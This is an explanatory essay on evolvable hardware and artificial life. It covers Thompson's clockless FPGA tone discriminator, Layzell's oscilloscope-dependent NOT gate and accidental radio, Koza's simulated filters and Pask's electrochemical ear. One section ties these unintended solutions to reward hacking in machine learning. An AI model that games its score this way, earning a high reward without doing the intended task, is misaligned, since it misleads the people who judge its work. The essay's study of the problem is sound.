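# What evolvable hardware and artificial life researchers learned from unintended solutions

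## Evolutionary search on chips and in simulation

Evolvable hardware is the field that uses evolutionary algorithms to design or adapt electronic circuits. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them, and makes new candidates by copying and altering the better ones. The formula or procedure that gives the score is the fitness function, the counterpart of the reward function in reinforcement learning. From the 1990s on, researchers who ran these algorithms on chips, robots and digital organisms often found candidates that scored well in ways they had not foreseen. Such candidates are unintended solutions, whether or not they turn out to be useful.

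Stoica's *Evolvable Hardware* traces the search methods to the 1960s, when engineers began to tune designs by mutation and selection. Chips that a computer could rewire repeatedly came much later. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that Hugo de Garis predicted in 1991 that circuits would be "grown" in special hardware, and that he and Tetsuya Higuchi set out the idea of evolvable hardware two years later. Higuchi's laboratory, the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, favoured industrial uses such as image compression for printers. At the University of Sussex, Adrian Thompson, Inman Harvey and Philip Husbands were more curious about what evolution would do without an engineer's habits. They worked among biologists, and their laboratory housed a large colony of wood ants, according to Discover's *Evolving A Conscious Machine*.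 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted electronics that could withstand heat, radiation and ageing on long missions. One scheme, described in NASA's *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics*, was to evolve a set of circuits for the same job, each suited to a small part of the temperature range.

Artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, machines or chemistry, developed alongside evolvable hardware. Many of its researchers evolved creatures and programs that existed only in software. The two communities overlapped, and hardware papers appeared at artificial life conferences.

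### One generation

Suppose the task is to find a circuit that computes the carry bit of a small adder. The circuit has three inputs, and its output should be 1 when at least two of them are 1. Three inputs have eight combinations, from 000 to 111, so a string of eight bits can describe any candidate circuit by listing its output for each combination in order. The right string is 00010111, but the algorithm has no access to it. It can only test each candidate on the eight combinations and count the correct outputs, which gives a score from 0 to 8. The algorithm can start with four random strings.

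| Candidate | String | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 00110110 | 6 |
| B | 10010011 | 6 |
| C | 01000101 | 5 |
| D | 11100100 | 2 |

Selection comes next. A common method, the tournament, draws two candidates at random and keeps the better one. If the draws are A with D and B with C, then A and B become parents. Recombination, or crossover, cuts both parents at the same place and swaps the tails. A cut after the second bit produces 00010011, which scores 7, better than both parents, and 10110110, which scores 5, worse than both.

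Mutation then flips each bit of the children with a probability of one in eight. Suppose the first child is unchanged and the second has its fifth bit flipped, which lowers its score to 4. The children replace C and D, raising the mean score from 4.75 to 5.75, and the loop repeats. The best string is now one flip away from the answer, and a copy of it has about a one in twenty chance of getting only that flip.

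In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley evolved a complete two-bit adder in simulation, using 30 candidates over 20,000 generations. Each candidate earned one point for every correct output bit in the full truth table, for a maximum of 96. Five of the ten runs on the smallest grid of gates reached the maximum. The search never checked how a candidate produced its outputs. Gordon and Bentley consider this a strength, writing that a circuit should be judged "according to what it does, not how it does it" so that evolution is free to design. Scoring only the outputs also allows unintended solutions.

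### Circuits made of data

On a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a string can specify a physical circuit rather than a table of answers, as it did in the example. An FPGA is a chip whose logic cells and wiring are configured by bits in its memory. The Sussex group used the Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains that each cell has links to its four neighbours and a unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs. The configuration bits determine which function the unit computes, which neighbours supply its inputs, and what the cell passes on in each direction. Configuring a ten-by-ten corner of the grid takes 1,800 bits, so the number of possible strings has 542 digits, and the chip will run any of them as a circuit.

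Those circuits may not be digital. A logic gate is a small group of transistors with high gain, meaning that a slight change in the input voltage produces a large change in the output. The gain drives the output to one end of its range, about 0 or 5 volts on this chip, which engineers read as 0 or 1. While switching, the output passes through every voltage in between and is briefly neither 0 nor 1.

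Design rules keep those moments from affecting the result. In a synchronous circuit, a clock makes each part wait until the voltages feeding it have settled. The manufacturer guarantees that they will settle in time over a stated range of temperatures and supply voltages. A design that follows the rules should therefore run on any chip of the type. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands point out in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that a designer who leaves some physical effects out of the model must also suppress them in the circuit, or the model will be wrong, and that this rules out a great many circuits that would work.

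A random configuration follows no such rules. It may connect the output of a NOT gate to its own input. Boolean logic has no consistent value for that circuit, because the output would have to be 1 whenever it was 0. The physical gate oscillates or settles at an intermediate voltage. How fast a loop of gates oscillates depends on the individual chip. Whitley and colleagues built an oscillator by hand from a chain of gates with no clock, loaded it onto four chips of the same model at room temperature, and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. A clocked design would hide that difference. When a search scores circuits on a real chip, the circuits it finds can depend on such differences. Thompson's evolved tone discriminator, which told two frequencies apart without a clock, used its gates in a thoroughly non-digital way.

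### In a simulator, on a chip, or both

De Garis called an evolutionary search extrinsic if it scores candidate circuits in a simulator and intrinsic if it runs every candidate on real hardware to score it.

John Koza's group practised extrinsic evolution on a large scale. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues evolved small programs, each a set of instructions for growing a circuit from a stub of wire. SPICE, a widely used circuit simulator, then calculated how each circuit would behave. One task was to evolve a lowpass filter, which lets slow oscillations through and blocks fast ones. The ideal output was 1 volt for frequencies below 1,000 Hz and 0 volts for those above 2,000 Hz. SPICE calculated the voltage at 101 frequencies from 1 to 100,000 Hz, and the score was the weighted sum of the deviations from the ideal, so lower was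 better. Deviations within tolerance (30 millivolts in the lower range, 1 millivolt in the upper) had a weight of one, and larger deviations had a weight of ten. The five frequencies in the gap between the ranges did not count. SPICE could not simulate many of the early circuits, and those received a penalty of 100 million.

The population was 640,000, spread over 64 processors. By generation 32, one run had produced a filter within tolerance at all 101 points. It had the ladder of inductors and capacitors found in Butterworth and Chebyshev filters, although Koza and colleagues had put no filter theory into the search. They then simulated this filter again in a second, commercial program. That check would expose a quirk of SPICE, but probably not an assumption that both simulators share.

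It is less clear whether Koza's circuits would work as physical hardware. Gordon and Bentley report that the group could not build many of them, because simulators often allow extremely high currents that no real component would carry. The simulation also kept the temperature at exactly 27°C, so selection did not favour circuits that would work at 35°C. Stoica is more forgiving and treats the work as a proof of concept, done without concern for building the circuits.

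Some methods make extrinsic results portable to real chips. Higuchi's laboratory had a chip that failed after about ten thousand reprogrammings, far too few for an evolutionary run, so the researchers scored candidates in a logic simulator and prohibited feedback loops. Without loops, a circuit's settled outputs do not depend on the timing of individual gates, so the real chip's outputs should match the simulator's. The restriction also prevents the search from finding any circuit that needs a loop.

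Analogue circuits can usually be tested faster in hardware than in simulation. Stoica gives the example of a converter whose real response is available in 10 microseconds, while a SPICE simulation of it would take, optimistically, one second. But Gordon and Bentley's simulated adder took only about four minutes for 600,000 evaluations on an ordinary processor of the time, because their simulator modelled only logic, not physics. When they moved to a real FPGA, loading each candidate took around a second, and their early runs failed because they had too few evaluations.

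Hardware also brings risks that a simulator does not. On some chips, a bad configuration lets two sources drive the same wire to different voltages, and the resulting current can destroy the device. The XC6216 was popular partly because no configuration could do this. On a later Xilinx chip, Gordon and Bentley had to restrict the wiring and prohibit eight of 48 possible connections. A subtler problem, which Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) point out in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, is that electric charge left over from one candidate can change the behaviour of the next.

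The same three researchers, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, proposed a compromise called mixtrinsic evolution, in which the search scores candidates partly in simulation and partly on hardware. In the "combined" version, every candidate runs in both and receives the average score. In the "complementary" version, each candidate is randomly assigned to one or the other. They tested this by evolving an AND gate, using a chip reconfigurable at the level of single transistors, with 30 candidates over 30 generations. Of two leading circuits from extrinsic evolution, the higher-scoring one failed on the chip and the other worked. A circuit from intrinsic evolution worked on the chip but failed in SPICE. In all ten mixtrinsic runs, five of each version, the best six circuits of the final generation behaved the same way in SPICE and on the chip.

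The experiment was small and used a very simple circuit, but the result is what one would expect, since a candidate that relies on a peculiarity of the chip or the simulator scores worse on the other. The method needs a working chip and a decent model of it, and it gives up any useful physical effects that the model leaves out. Stoica and colleagues noticed that one could also do the reverse and reward circuits that work on the chip but fail in the simulator, to find physical effects missing from the model. Their first attempts produced such circuits.

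### Two kinds of fault

Most unintended solutions result from one of two faults. The first is a score that rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. Whitley and colleagues tried to evolve an oscillator with a set frequency. Their equipment counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score improved as the count approached the target. The best circuit held its output high and let it dip at irregular intervals, and each recovery counted as a pulse. The count was right, but the output was not a steady oscillation, and on repeated measurement it strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

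In other cases the score measures the right thing, but the test environment allows something nobody intended. Stoica and colleagues saw circuits that performed well in the rapid sequence of tests during evolution but poorly when tested alone. The target response was sound, but the testing routine had allowed leftover charge to help. The same kind of fault allowed impossible currents in Koza's simulated circuits and let another evolved "oscillator" pick up a radio signal from nearby computers.

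The line between the two is blurred, because an experimenter can often blame the same failure on either the score or the way the circuit was tested. If a circuit has an impossible current, the fault could lie in a simulator that allows it or a score that fails to penalise it, and fixing either would work. Similarly, if the test of the carry circuit covered only the inputs 000, 001, 010 and 111, a plain AND gate would get full marks, and one could equally blame the score or the choice of tests. Better tests can't always settle the matter, because trying every combination of 80 inputs, at a million per second, would take about 38 billion years. The distinction still helps experimenters decide where to look first when something has gone wrong.

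Machine learning researchers later called this experience reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applied the term to evolutionary computation and remarked that nearly everyone in that field had already encountered the problem. Lehman attributes it to an incomplete or incorrect fitness function, though "incomplete" can be read broadly enough to include most faults of the environment too.

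Not every unintended solution is reward hacking. Koza and colleagues also evolved a controller for a simulated robot that could not turn on the spot and had to reach its target as quickly as possible. For some nearby targets, the controller first steered the robot away and then circled back. This is the correct tactic for those targets, although nothing in the score hinted at it.

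## Experiments on physical hardware

### A tone discriminator with no clock

Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator was another unintended solution that did what its designer wanted. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Such a circuit could decode binary data sent down a telephone line as two pitches. The task is trivial with a clock to count against, or a resistor and capacitor to set a delay, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought it impossible. The circuit had to work inside a ten-by-ten corner of a Xilinx XC6216, where each cell responds to its inputs in under 5 nanoseconds. One cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

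The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To score a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts in random order, five of each tone, with no gaps. The score depended on how much the circuit's average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best candidate of each generation passed into the next unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents drawn by rank, with the top candidate averaging twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped 2.7 bits per string on average. Each evaluation took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations required roughly two weeks of evaluation. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

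An oscilloscope on the output pin showed each circuit's output. No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output, but the high half of each wave had a ripple too fast for the chip's gates to produce as proper logic. At generation 650, the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional drops, but still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100, it held an almost perfect 5 volts only for the 1 kHz tone.

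By generation 1,400 the tidy behaviour had disappeared, and the output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with very odd waveforms in both cases. Thompson thought a digital designer would find the waveforms at generation 2,550 absurd. By generation 2,800 the output had reversed, and was now low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The reversal did not lower the score, which did not depend on which tone produced the higher output. The only remaining fault was rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. At generation 3,500 the oscilloscope photographs showed exactly the desired output, though rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Nothing visible changed in the next thousand generations. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no perceptible delay.

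### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then investigated how much of the corner the circuit was using. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output and discarded the rest, which removed about half of the cells and wires. But a cell can have a path to the output and still contribute nothing, so he next clamped cells, which means holding a cell's output at a constant 0 or 1 whatever its inputs do. If the circuit still worked, that cell's signal was unnecessary.

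A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and scored the circuit again with longer tests than those used during evolution. If performance fell, the program removed the clamp. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, building up the largest set of cells that could stay clamped at once. The method was too coarse for the top-left corner, where each clamp reduced performance too little for the program to detect, but the reductions added up. Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

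Thirty-two cells affected the circuit's behaviour, although a few of them had no path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner produced unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, lower on the right, severely degraded the circuit. Two working connections passed through that cell, but no neighbour received the output of its own logic, so its influence must have travelled outside the normal wiring. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components, but did not establish which.

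This is substrate exploitation, the use of properties of the chip, simulator, test rig or surroundings that the designer did not consider. Clamping is good evidence for it, because Thompson changed one thing and saw the behaviour change. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because it can show that a cell matters but not how the circuit measures time, which Thompson could only guess.

### A NOT gate that needed an oscilloscope

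Probes cannot reach the inside of an FPGA, so Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, built a test bed on which every junction can be measured. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that can connect plug-in components, such as transistors, in any combination. The switches were meant to make connections, but each also behaves like a small resistor.

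The switches' resistance soon proved useful. Layzell's first task was a NOT gate, whose output should be high when its input is low and vice versa. One run started with 49 random candidates and a poor hand-made gate containing a single transistor. Over 470 generations the best score tripled, mainly because mutations had turned on spare switches in parallel, a use nobody had planned. This was sound engineering, because resistors in parallel have a lower combined resistance, and a low resistance between the transistor and the 0-volt line made the output swing more widely.

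The next run started from random strings only. It produced nothing reliable for about 2,000 generations, then evolved a near-perfect gate within 50 more. The circuit had no connection to the 0-volt line, so in theory no current could flow and the gate should have done nothing. The current was leaving through the ten-million-ohm input of the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working.

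In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell also simulated the circuit with a plain resistance in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked. Layzell had replaced the transistors with others of the same type and got almost identical scores, which rules out a dependence on particular transistors. Few unintended solutions have such a complete explanation. The score measured the right voltages, but the oscilloscope was part of the circuit during testing, so a candidate that needed it had no disadvantage.

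### Oscillators and a radio

Layzell then used the board for a harder task, an oscillator that would run at 25 kHz using ten transistors and no capacitors. In most oscillators, a capacitor discharging through a resistor sets the frequency. Lower frequencies need larger capacitors, which are difficult to make on a chip. The tone discriminator had given reason to hope that the stray electrical properties of other components could provide the timing instead.

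The difficulty was getting started. Unlike loops of logic gates, transistors oscillate only when the voltages on them are within narrow limits, and a random circuit is extremely unlikely to meet those conditions. Bird and Layzell report that preliminary runs, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, confirmed this. If no candidate oscillates, all of them score the same and selection has nothing to work with. Layzell therefore rewarded the amplitude of any output, even if it was only noise. The fitness function became:

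```
fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)    if f > 60 Hz
fitness = a                                                        if f ≤ 60 Hz
```

Here *a* is the amplitude of the output and *f* is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, for a total of 2 milliseconds. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings are *f_min* and *f_max*, and their ratio is 1 if the frequency is steady. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals the target and shrinks as *f* moves away from it. The constant *k* comes from the instrument that measured frequency, a converter that put out 3 volts for a 25 kHz signal. A steady 20 kHz would earn 80% of the possible frequency credit, or 72% if the lowest reading were a tenth below the highest. The cut-off at 60 Hz prevented candidates from earning frequency credit for the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

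Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with an output within 1% of 25 kHz and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits also had high scores, but on the oscilloscope their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, not oscillating.

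Early on, no candidate oscillated, so the formula's second term was worth nothing and the candidate with the largest output won. That favoured amplifiers, and an amplifier with no intended input will amplify whatever reaches it. To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it does not drain away the faint signal. The board's copper tracks could act as an aerial when they led to an open switch, which has an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Once a circuit had amplified a signal beyond 10 millivolts, the converter registered a frequency and the second term began to count. The signal was not stable for long, but it only had to be stable for 2 milliseconds, the time 50 cycles take at 25 kHz. Over that period, *f_min* and *f_max* were close enough for the circuit to score as though it had produced the oscillation itself.

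Both kinds of fault contributed to this result. The score rewarded noise, and the laboratory supplied a signal that counted as an oscillation. Screening the board from radio waves or removing the amplitude term would have prevented the problem, but without that term the ten real oscillators would probably not have evolved.

Bird and Layzell had direct evidence for the high impedance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the board, stayed up while the person remained there, and fell if the person was earthed. The link to the computers is more of an inference, and they word it cautiously. They do not report switching the computers off to see whether the signal vanished.

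### The soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings. They ran well until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Tiny disturbances in the supply voltage apparently affected them, even though the power supplies were of laboratory quality and the mains had extensive filtering.

Bird and Layzell found that a circuit that had stopped oscillating would start again when they reloaded it onto the board, whether the soldering iron was on or off. The circuit therefore didn't need the iron, but it did need its switches to be set in the original order. When they set the same switches in a different order, the connections were identical but the circuit did not oscillate. They suggest that the oscillation depended on some initial condition left by the original sequence, such as an electric charge. If so, the oscillation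 was easy to interrupt, and unplugging the iron interrupted it.

This dependence is harder to notice than the dependence on the oscilloscope. A circuit diagram would not reveal it, because the diagram records which switches are on but not the order in which they were set. The testing routine always set the switches in the same order, so it never checked whether a candidate worked with a different one.

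Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones also changed the frequency of an evolved oscillator by as much as 30%. The NOT gate had passed the same test easily, so a substitution that doesn't affect one evolved circuit can disrupt another from the same board.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had constructed its own sensor in a comparable way. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), presented it in 1958 at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory. It used no transistors and no evolutionary algorithm. Pask put small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a current supply. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid, so it attracted more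 current and lasted, while threads that carried no current dissolved. The total current was limited, so the threads competed for it.

Pask rewarded the dish by increasing the current, which allowed more growth, but he did not specify the shape of that growth. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution all affect the threads. A structure grew if it happened to respond to one of these in a way that brought more current. After about half a day of training, one dish could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, nearly the same task that Thompson gave the FPGA four decades later. Pask trained others to detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

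*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) traces the first ear to a night in 1956 or 1957, before the 1958 presentation, that Pask spent with Stafford Beer, who ran cybernetics research for a steel company. The two had been cutting pieces out of the threads and watching them grow back. They wanted a less predictable challenge, so they hung a microphone out of a window in London to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, and the dish began to respond to the sound. Beer told this story more than forty years later and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Pask's own 1959 report of the two-tone experiment is stronger evidence.

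Bird and Layzell argue that the ear and the radio share three properties: both were physical devices in a real environment, their parts had no fixed function, and those parts were sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. But only the ear was what its makers wanted. Pask and Beer rewarded the dish for responding to sound, though they did not foresee how it would do so. Layzell wanted an oscillator, and the radio scored well without being one.

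The resemblance is also not evidence that one experiment led to the other. Layzell's 1998 report presents the motherboard as an answer to the limitations of FPGAs, and cites Thompson repeatedly but never Pask.

### For and against constraints

The Sussex researchers could have prevented most of this by imposing a clock, prohibiting feedback loops or keeping transistors within their normal operating ranges. They deliberately left such constraints out. Thompson argues that human designers need these constraints because without them they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit at once. An evolutionary search only measures how each candidate behaves, so it can work without the constraints and reach circuits that no engineer would try.

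One hoped-for benefit was smaller circuits. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the tone discriminator used much less silicon than a human design would, but conceded that a designer of genius might prove this wrong. A robot called Mr Chips provides better evidence, because the researchers compared the search with and without a constraint. Thompson and colleagues evolved a controller that used two sonars to keep this two-wheeled robot away from the walls of a small arena. An engineer would normally build one circuit to time the echoes, another to calculate a speed for each wheel and a third to generate pulses for the motors. The evolved controller took in the raw echoes and drove the motors directly, with 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops, which store one bit each. The string that described each candidate also determined which signals had to wait for a clock and which could run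 freely. Layzell mentions further experiments in which every signal had to follow the clock and evolution failed.

Unconstrained evolution does not always save parts, though. Layzell made ten transistors available for a NOT gate and used a score that did not reward small circuits. The best circuit used eight transistors and failed if any one was missing. It performed no better than the gate that relied on the oscilloscope and needed only one of its two transistors.

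Even when a circuit really does use fewer components, it may work in a narrower range of conditions, as one of Layzell's examples shows. The BC109, a common transistor, has a typical gain of 350, but individual specimens range from 200 to 800. An engineer who measures the gain of one specimen can build an amplifier around it with only two external resistors, but the amplifier will fail if anybody replaces that transistor with another BC109. The standard design works with any specimen above a minimum gain and needs about four times as many external components. The additional parts widen the operational envelope, the range of conditions, such as temperature, supply voltage and individual chip, in which a circuit is required to work. Thompson's discriminator worked perfectly over about 10°C, whereas Layzell gives most commercial chips a range of around ±60°C. The number of cells or transistors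 is a poor measure of economy unless the circuits being compared have to work over the same range.

Bird and Layzell put more weight on new kinds of sensor. The programmer of a simulation decides which features of the environment to include and how each one affects a sensor, so a simulated creature can sense only what the programmer has allowed for. A physical circuit is exposed to everything in the room. Nobody had specified radio waves as an input, and the motherboard had no part meant to be an aerial. They conclude that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new sensor. This is convincing for physical effects that the simulation leaves out, but less so for effects that a programmer has included without realising what they make possible. The radio was also useful to no one in the laboratory, and a robot builder who wanted such a sensor would still have to reward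 it, as Pask did.

Layzell also hoped that engineers would learn techniques from evolved circuits, but unconstrained circuits are the hardest to understand. Bird and Layzell simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit, and the simulated versions did not oscillate.

Bird and Layzell acknowledge that their circuits sometimes use very particular conditions and therefore "do not always generalise well". They compare the circuits to organisms that become efficient specialists in a stable habitat, and say that only a variable habitat produces generalists. Thompson says the outstanding problem of the approach is that a circuit can become too closely fitted to the exact conditions in which it evolved. Thompson and colleagues had already seen this problem in a 1995 simulation. They evolved an oscillator from 100 simulated logic gates, each with a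 random delay that stayed fixed throughout the run. When they gave the gates new random delays, the finished oscillator was no better than a random circuit.

Their remedy, which follows from the comparison with habitats, is to score each circuit while varying whatever it should tolerate. Thompson planned to test every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. Thompson and colleagues expected that a circuit that tolerated such variation would still exploit the physics of its components far more than a conventional design could. Layzell saw no other practical way to get reproducible circuits that work over a wide temperature range, but worried that this approach would rule out useful effects before anyone had discovered them. A physical effect that differs from chip to chip is of no use to a circuit that has to work on all of them. The case for unconstrained evolution therefore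 depends on how many useful effects are the same on every chip and still missing from engineers' models, which none of these experiments measured.

### How often it happens

The hardware experiments show that evolved circuits can exploit physical effects their designers ignored and, for some circuits, how they do so. The experiments are much less informative about how common this is. The only success rate among them is Layzell's ten oscillators in 20 runs, which measures how often runs reached the target, not how often circuits exploited such effects. Bird and Layzell write that "some" circuits amplified radio signals and "some" oscillators stopped when the soldering iron lost its power, but give no number for either. Nobody tested every successful circuit for every such dependence. The researchers discovered the dependence on the oscilloscope and the soldering iron because somebody happened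 to unplug them, and a circuit that relied on something permanently present, such as the building's wiring, would have gone unnoticed.

The tone discriminator is a single case. The 50 strings in its population had become very similar before their scores began to rise, so the 5,000 generations tested variations on one design rather than thousands of independent designs. Earlier experiments with a cruder score had failed. *Evolution in Materio* describes a later experiment, loosely based on Thompson's, that used a piece of material instead of an FPGA to distinguish tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. It produced a working discriminator, but not on every attempt.

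Publication makes the problem worse, since researchers are more likely to write up a circuit that turns out to be a radio than one that works as expected. Larger collections have the same limitation. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and call such behaviour commonplace. They chose the accounts rather than sampling them, so the collection cannot show how often such behaviour occurs.

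Repeating the hardware experiments would help, but this was difficult for a long time. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, to which Thompson's chip belonged, and manufacturers stopped publishing what each configuration bit does, for cost and security reasons. Researchers could not evolve the bits directly again until others worked out the format of a different company's chip. In 2021, Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve a tone discriminator on that chip.

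## Attempts to explain how evolved circuits work

Thompson's 1997 account of the tone discriminator did not explain how a circuit with no clock could measure time. Two years later, Thompson and Layzell published an analysis of the same circuit. They wanted to know whether an engineer could rely on a circuit so strange that parts of it might never be explained.

### Questions with definite answers

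Engineers usually explain a circuit by functional decomposition. They divide it into parts with separate jobs, such as a filter and an amplifier, which affect one another only through those jobs. Once they know what the filter does, they can ignore how it works. This method works because designers divide the problem in the same way before building the circuit. An evolutionary search has no such plan, and the circuit it finds may contain no part identifiable as a timer, for example. Thompson and Layzell therefore decided that "understanding" was too vague a goal for such a circuit and instead asked narrower questions about whether it was fit for use.

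The most important question was whether the circuit would keep working. Each test during evolution had lasted about five seconds, and a circuit that passes can still fail later for two reasons. Its surroundings or components may change, through heat, electrical noise or ageing. It may also fail without any outside cause, since even a simple dynamical system can run normally for a long time and then abruptly change its behaviour, perhaps permanently. Selection rarely detects this second kind of failure. If a circuit misbehaves for an instant once a day, a given five-second test has about one chance in 17,000 of catching it. Longer tests would catch more failures, but testing was already the slowest part of the search.

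Analysis could help if it showed that the circuit's structure made such a failure unlikely. Engineers can also surround an unreliable circuit with a simpler one that detects a failure and resets it, and even partial knowledge of how the circuit fails would help them design that protection.

Any circuit that performs the task gives the right output for both tones, so the discriminator's normal output would reveal little about how it works. Thompson and Layzell had to look inside the circuit or put it in abnormal conditions. They thought some of the methods had more in common with neuroscience than with electronic engineering.

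### From working cells to a logic diagram

Clamping had already shown that only 32 of the 100 cells mattered, including the few with no wire to the output. The next step was to try other input frequencies. Thompson had found that the output stayed at 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz and at 5 volts above 4.5 kHz. At frequencies in between, it switched rapidly from one voltage to the other, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose. The output was always at one of these two voltages, which suggested that at least part of the circuit might make sense as digital logic.

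Observing the internal signals was harder because the two researchers had to alter the configuration to carry one signal at a time to an outside pin. The extra connection added an electrical load. Some probes changed the circuit's behaviour, and others stopped it from telling the tones apart, which made their readings poor evidence of how it had done so. The researchers still observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was working.

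They assumed for the moment that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram to work out what those signals should look like. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C. It contained several loops with no clock, so it was unlikely to capture everything the circuit did. But in many of its gates, one input can make the others irrelevant. For example, if one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input does, which breaks any loop that passes through the other input.

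When the input to the whole circuit is high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in those two parts reach fixed values, which they keep until the input falls. Part C has its own loop, which supplies the circuit's output. While B's gates hold fixed values, this loop feeds the output back to itself unchanged after about 9 nanoseconds. The loop can oscillate briefly, but it is most stable when holding a constant 0 or 1, so it acts as a memory.

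### Measuring time while standing still

Thompson and Layzell then tried single pulses, which the circuit had never received during evolution. The high half of a 10 kHz wave lasts 50 microseconds, and that of a 1 kHz wave lasts 500. After one short pulse the output went high, and further short pulses left it there. A single long pulse brought it back down. The output changed only when a pulse ended, and it reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, provided the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after each pulse.

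These results seem to contradict the logic diagram. According to the diagram, no gate switches for more than 99.9% of even the short pulse, so nothing in the circuit can be counting during that time. Yet the output a fifth of a microsecond after the pulse ends depends on how long the pulse lasted.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. They first measured power consumption. A chip of this type draws current mainly when its internal voltages change, so an active circuit should use more power than an idle one. During the pulse, consumption fell to its resting level. The probes also showed no activity in any of the loops.

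That left the possibility of glitches, signals so brief that they might circulate inside the chip but fade before they reached a pin. The two researchers built a detector on the chip, using two spare cells as a flip-flop that a passing glitch would set. They expected it to catch any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds. It detected nothing in any loop during a pulse. Because each of these methods would miss different things, their agreement is strong evidence that the circuit was still.

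Simulation was less successful. Thompson and Layzell modelled the circuit in a version of SPICE and tried many combinations of time delay and stray capacitance, but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. Its activity did stop within a few tens of nanoseconds, as expected from the diagram. They also rebuilt the circuit from separate chips, imitating the way the FPGA forms its gates and matching the relative delays. Every signal in this version was easy to access, but the circuit still did not work, and it too showed no activity during a pulse.

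Both failures suggest that the timing depended on something in the FPGA's silicon that neither copy included, but they don't show what it was. A copy can also fail because one delay is slightly wrong, which is hard to rule out in a circuit this sensitive.

### The first ancestor that responded to frequency

Thompson and Layzell found their most useful clue in the evolutionary record. A new ability may be easier to understand when it first appears than after thousands of generations of refinement, so they examined the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency. Its output was low during a pulse. Afterwards, it produced a stable, long-lasting oscillation at one of two frequencies, depending on the length of the pulse. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency.

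This gave them two almost identical circuits, only one of which had the ability. Their logic diagrams were the same. The mutations had changed details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored. These changes alter the physical connections but not the logic. The feedback loops were also identical, which is further evidence against circulating glitches.

Part A of the final circuit showed a similar pair of oscillations, which allowed Thompson and Layzell to reconstruct most of the process. When the input goes high, A and B stop changing, and while they are static, some physical property of the chip changes with time. When the input drops, the loops in A begin to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation depend on how far the property has changed. Parts B and C turn differences in this oscillation into a steady high or low output, and C mostly holds it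 there until the next pulse ends.

They understood the later stages well enough to reproduce them in simulation. The delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial, and the puzzling cells with no wire to the output all lay on or right beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. Clamping the cells therefore caused errors by disrupting delicate timing, although how a cell physically affects a neighbouring signal remained unresolved.

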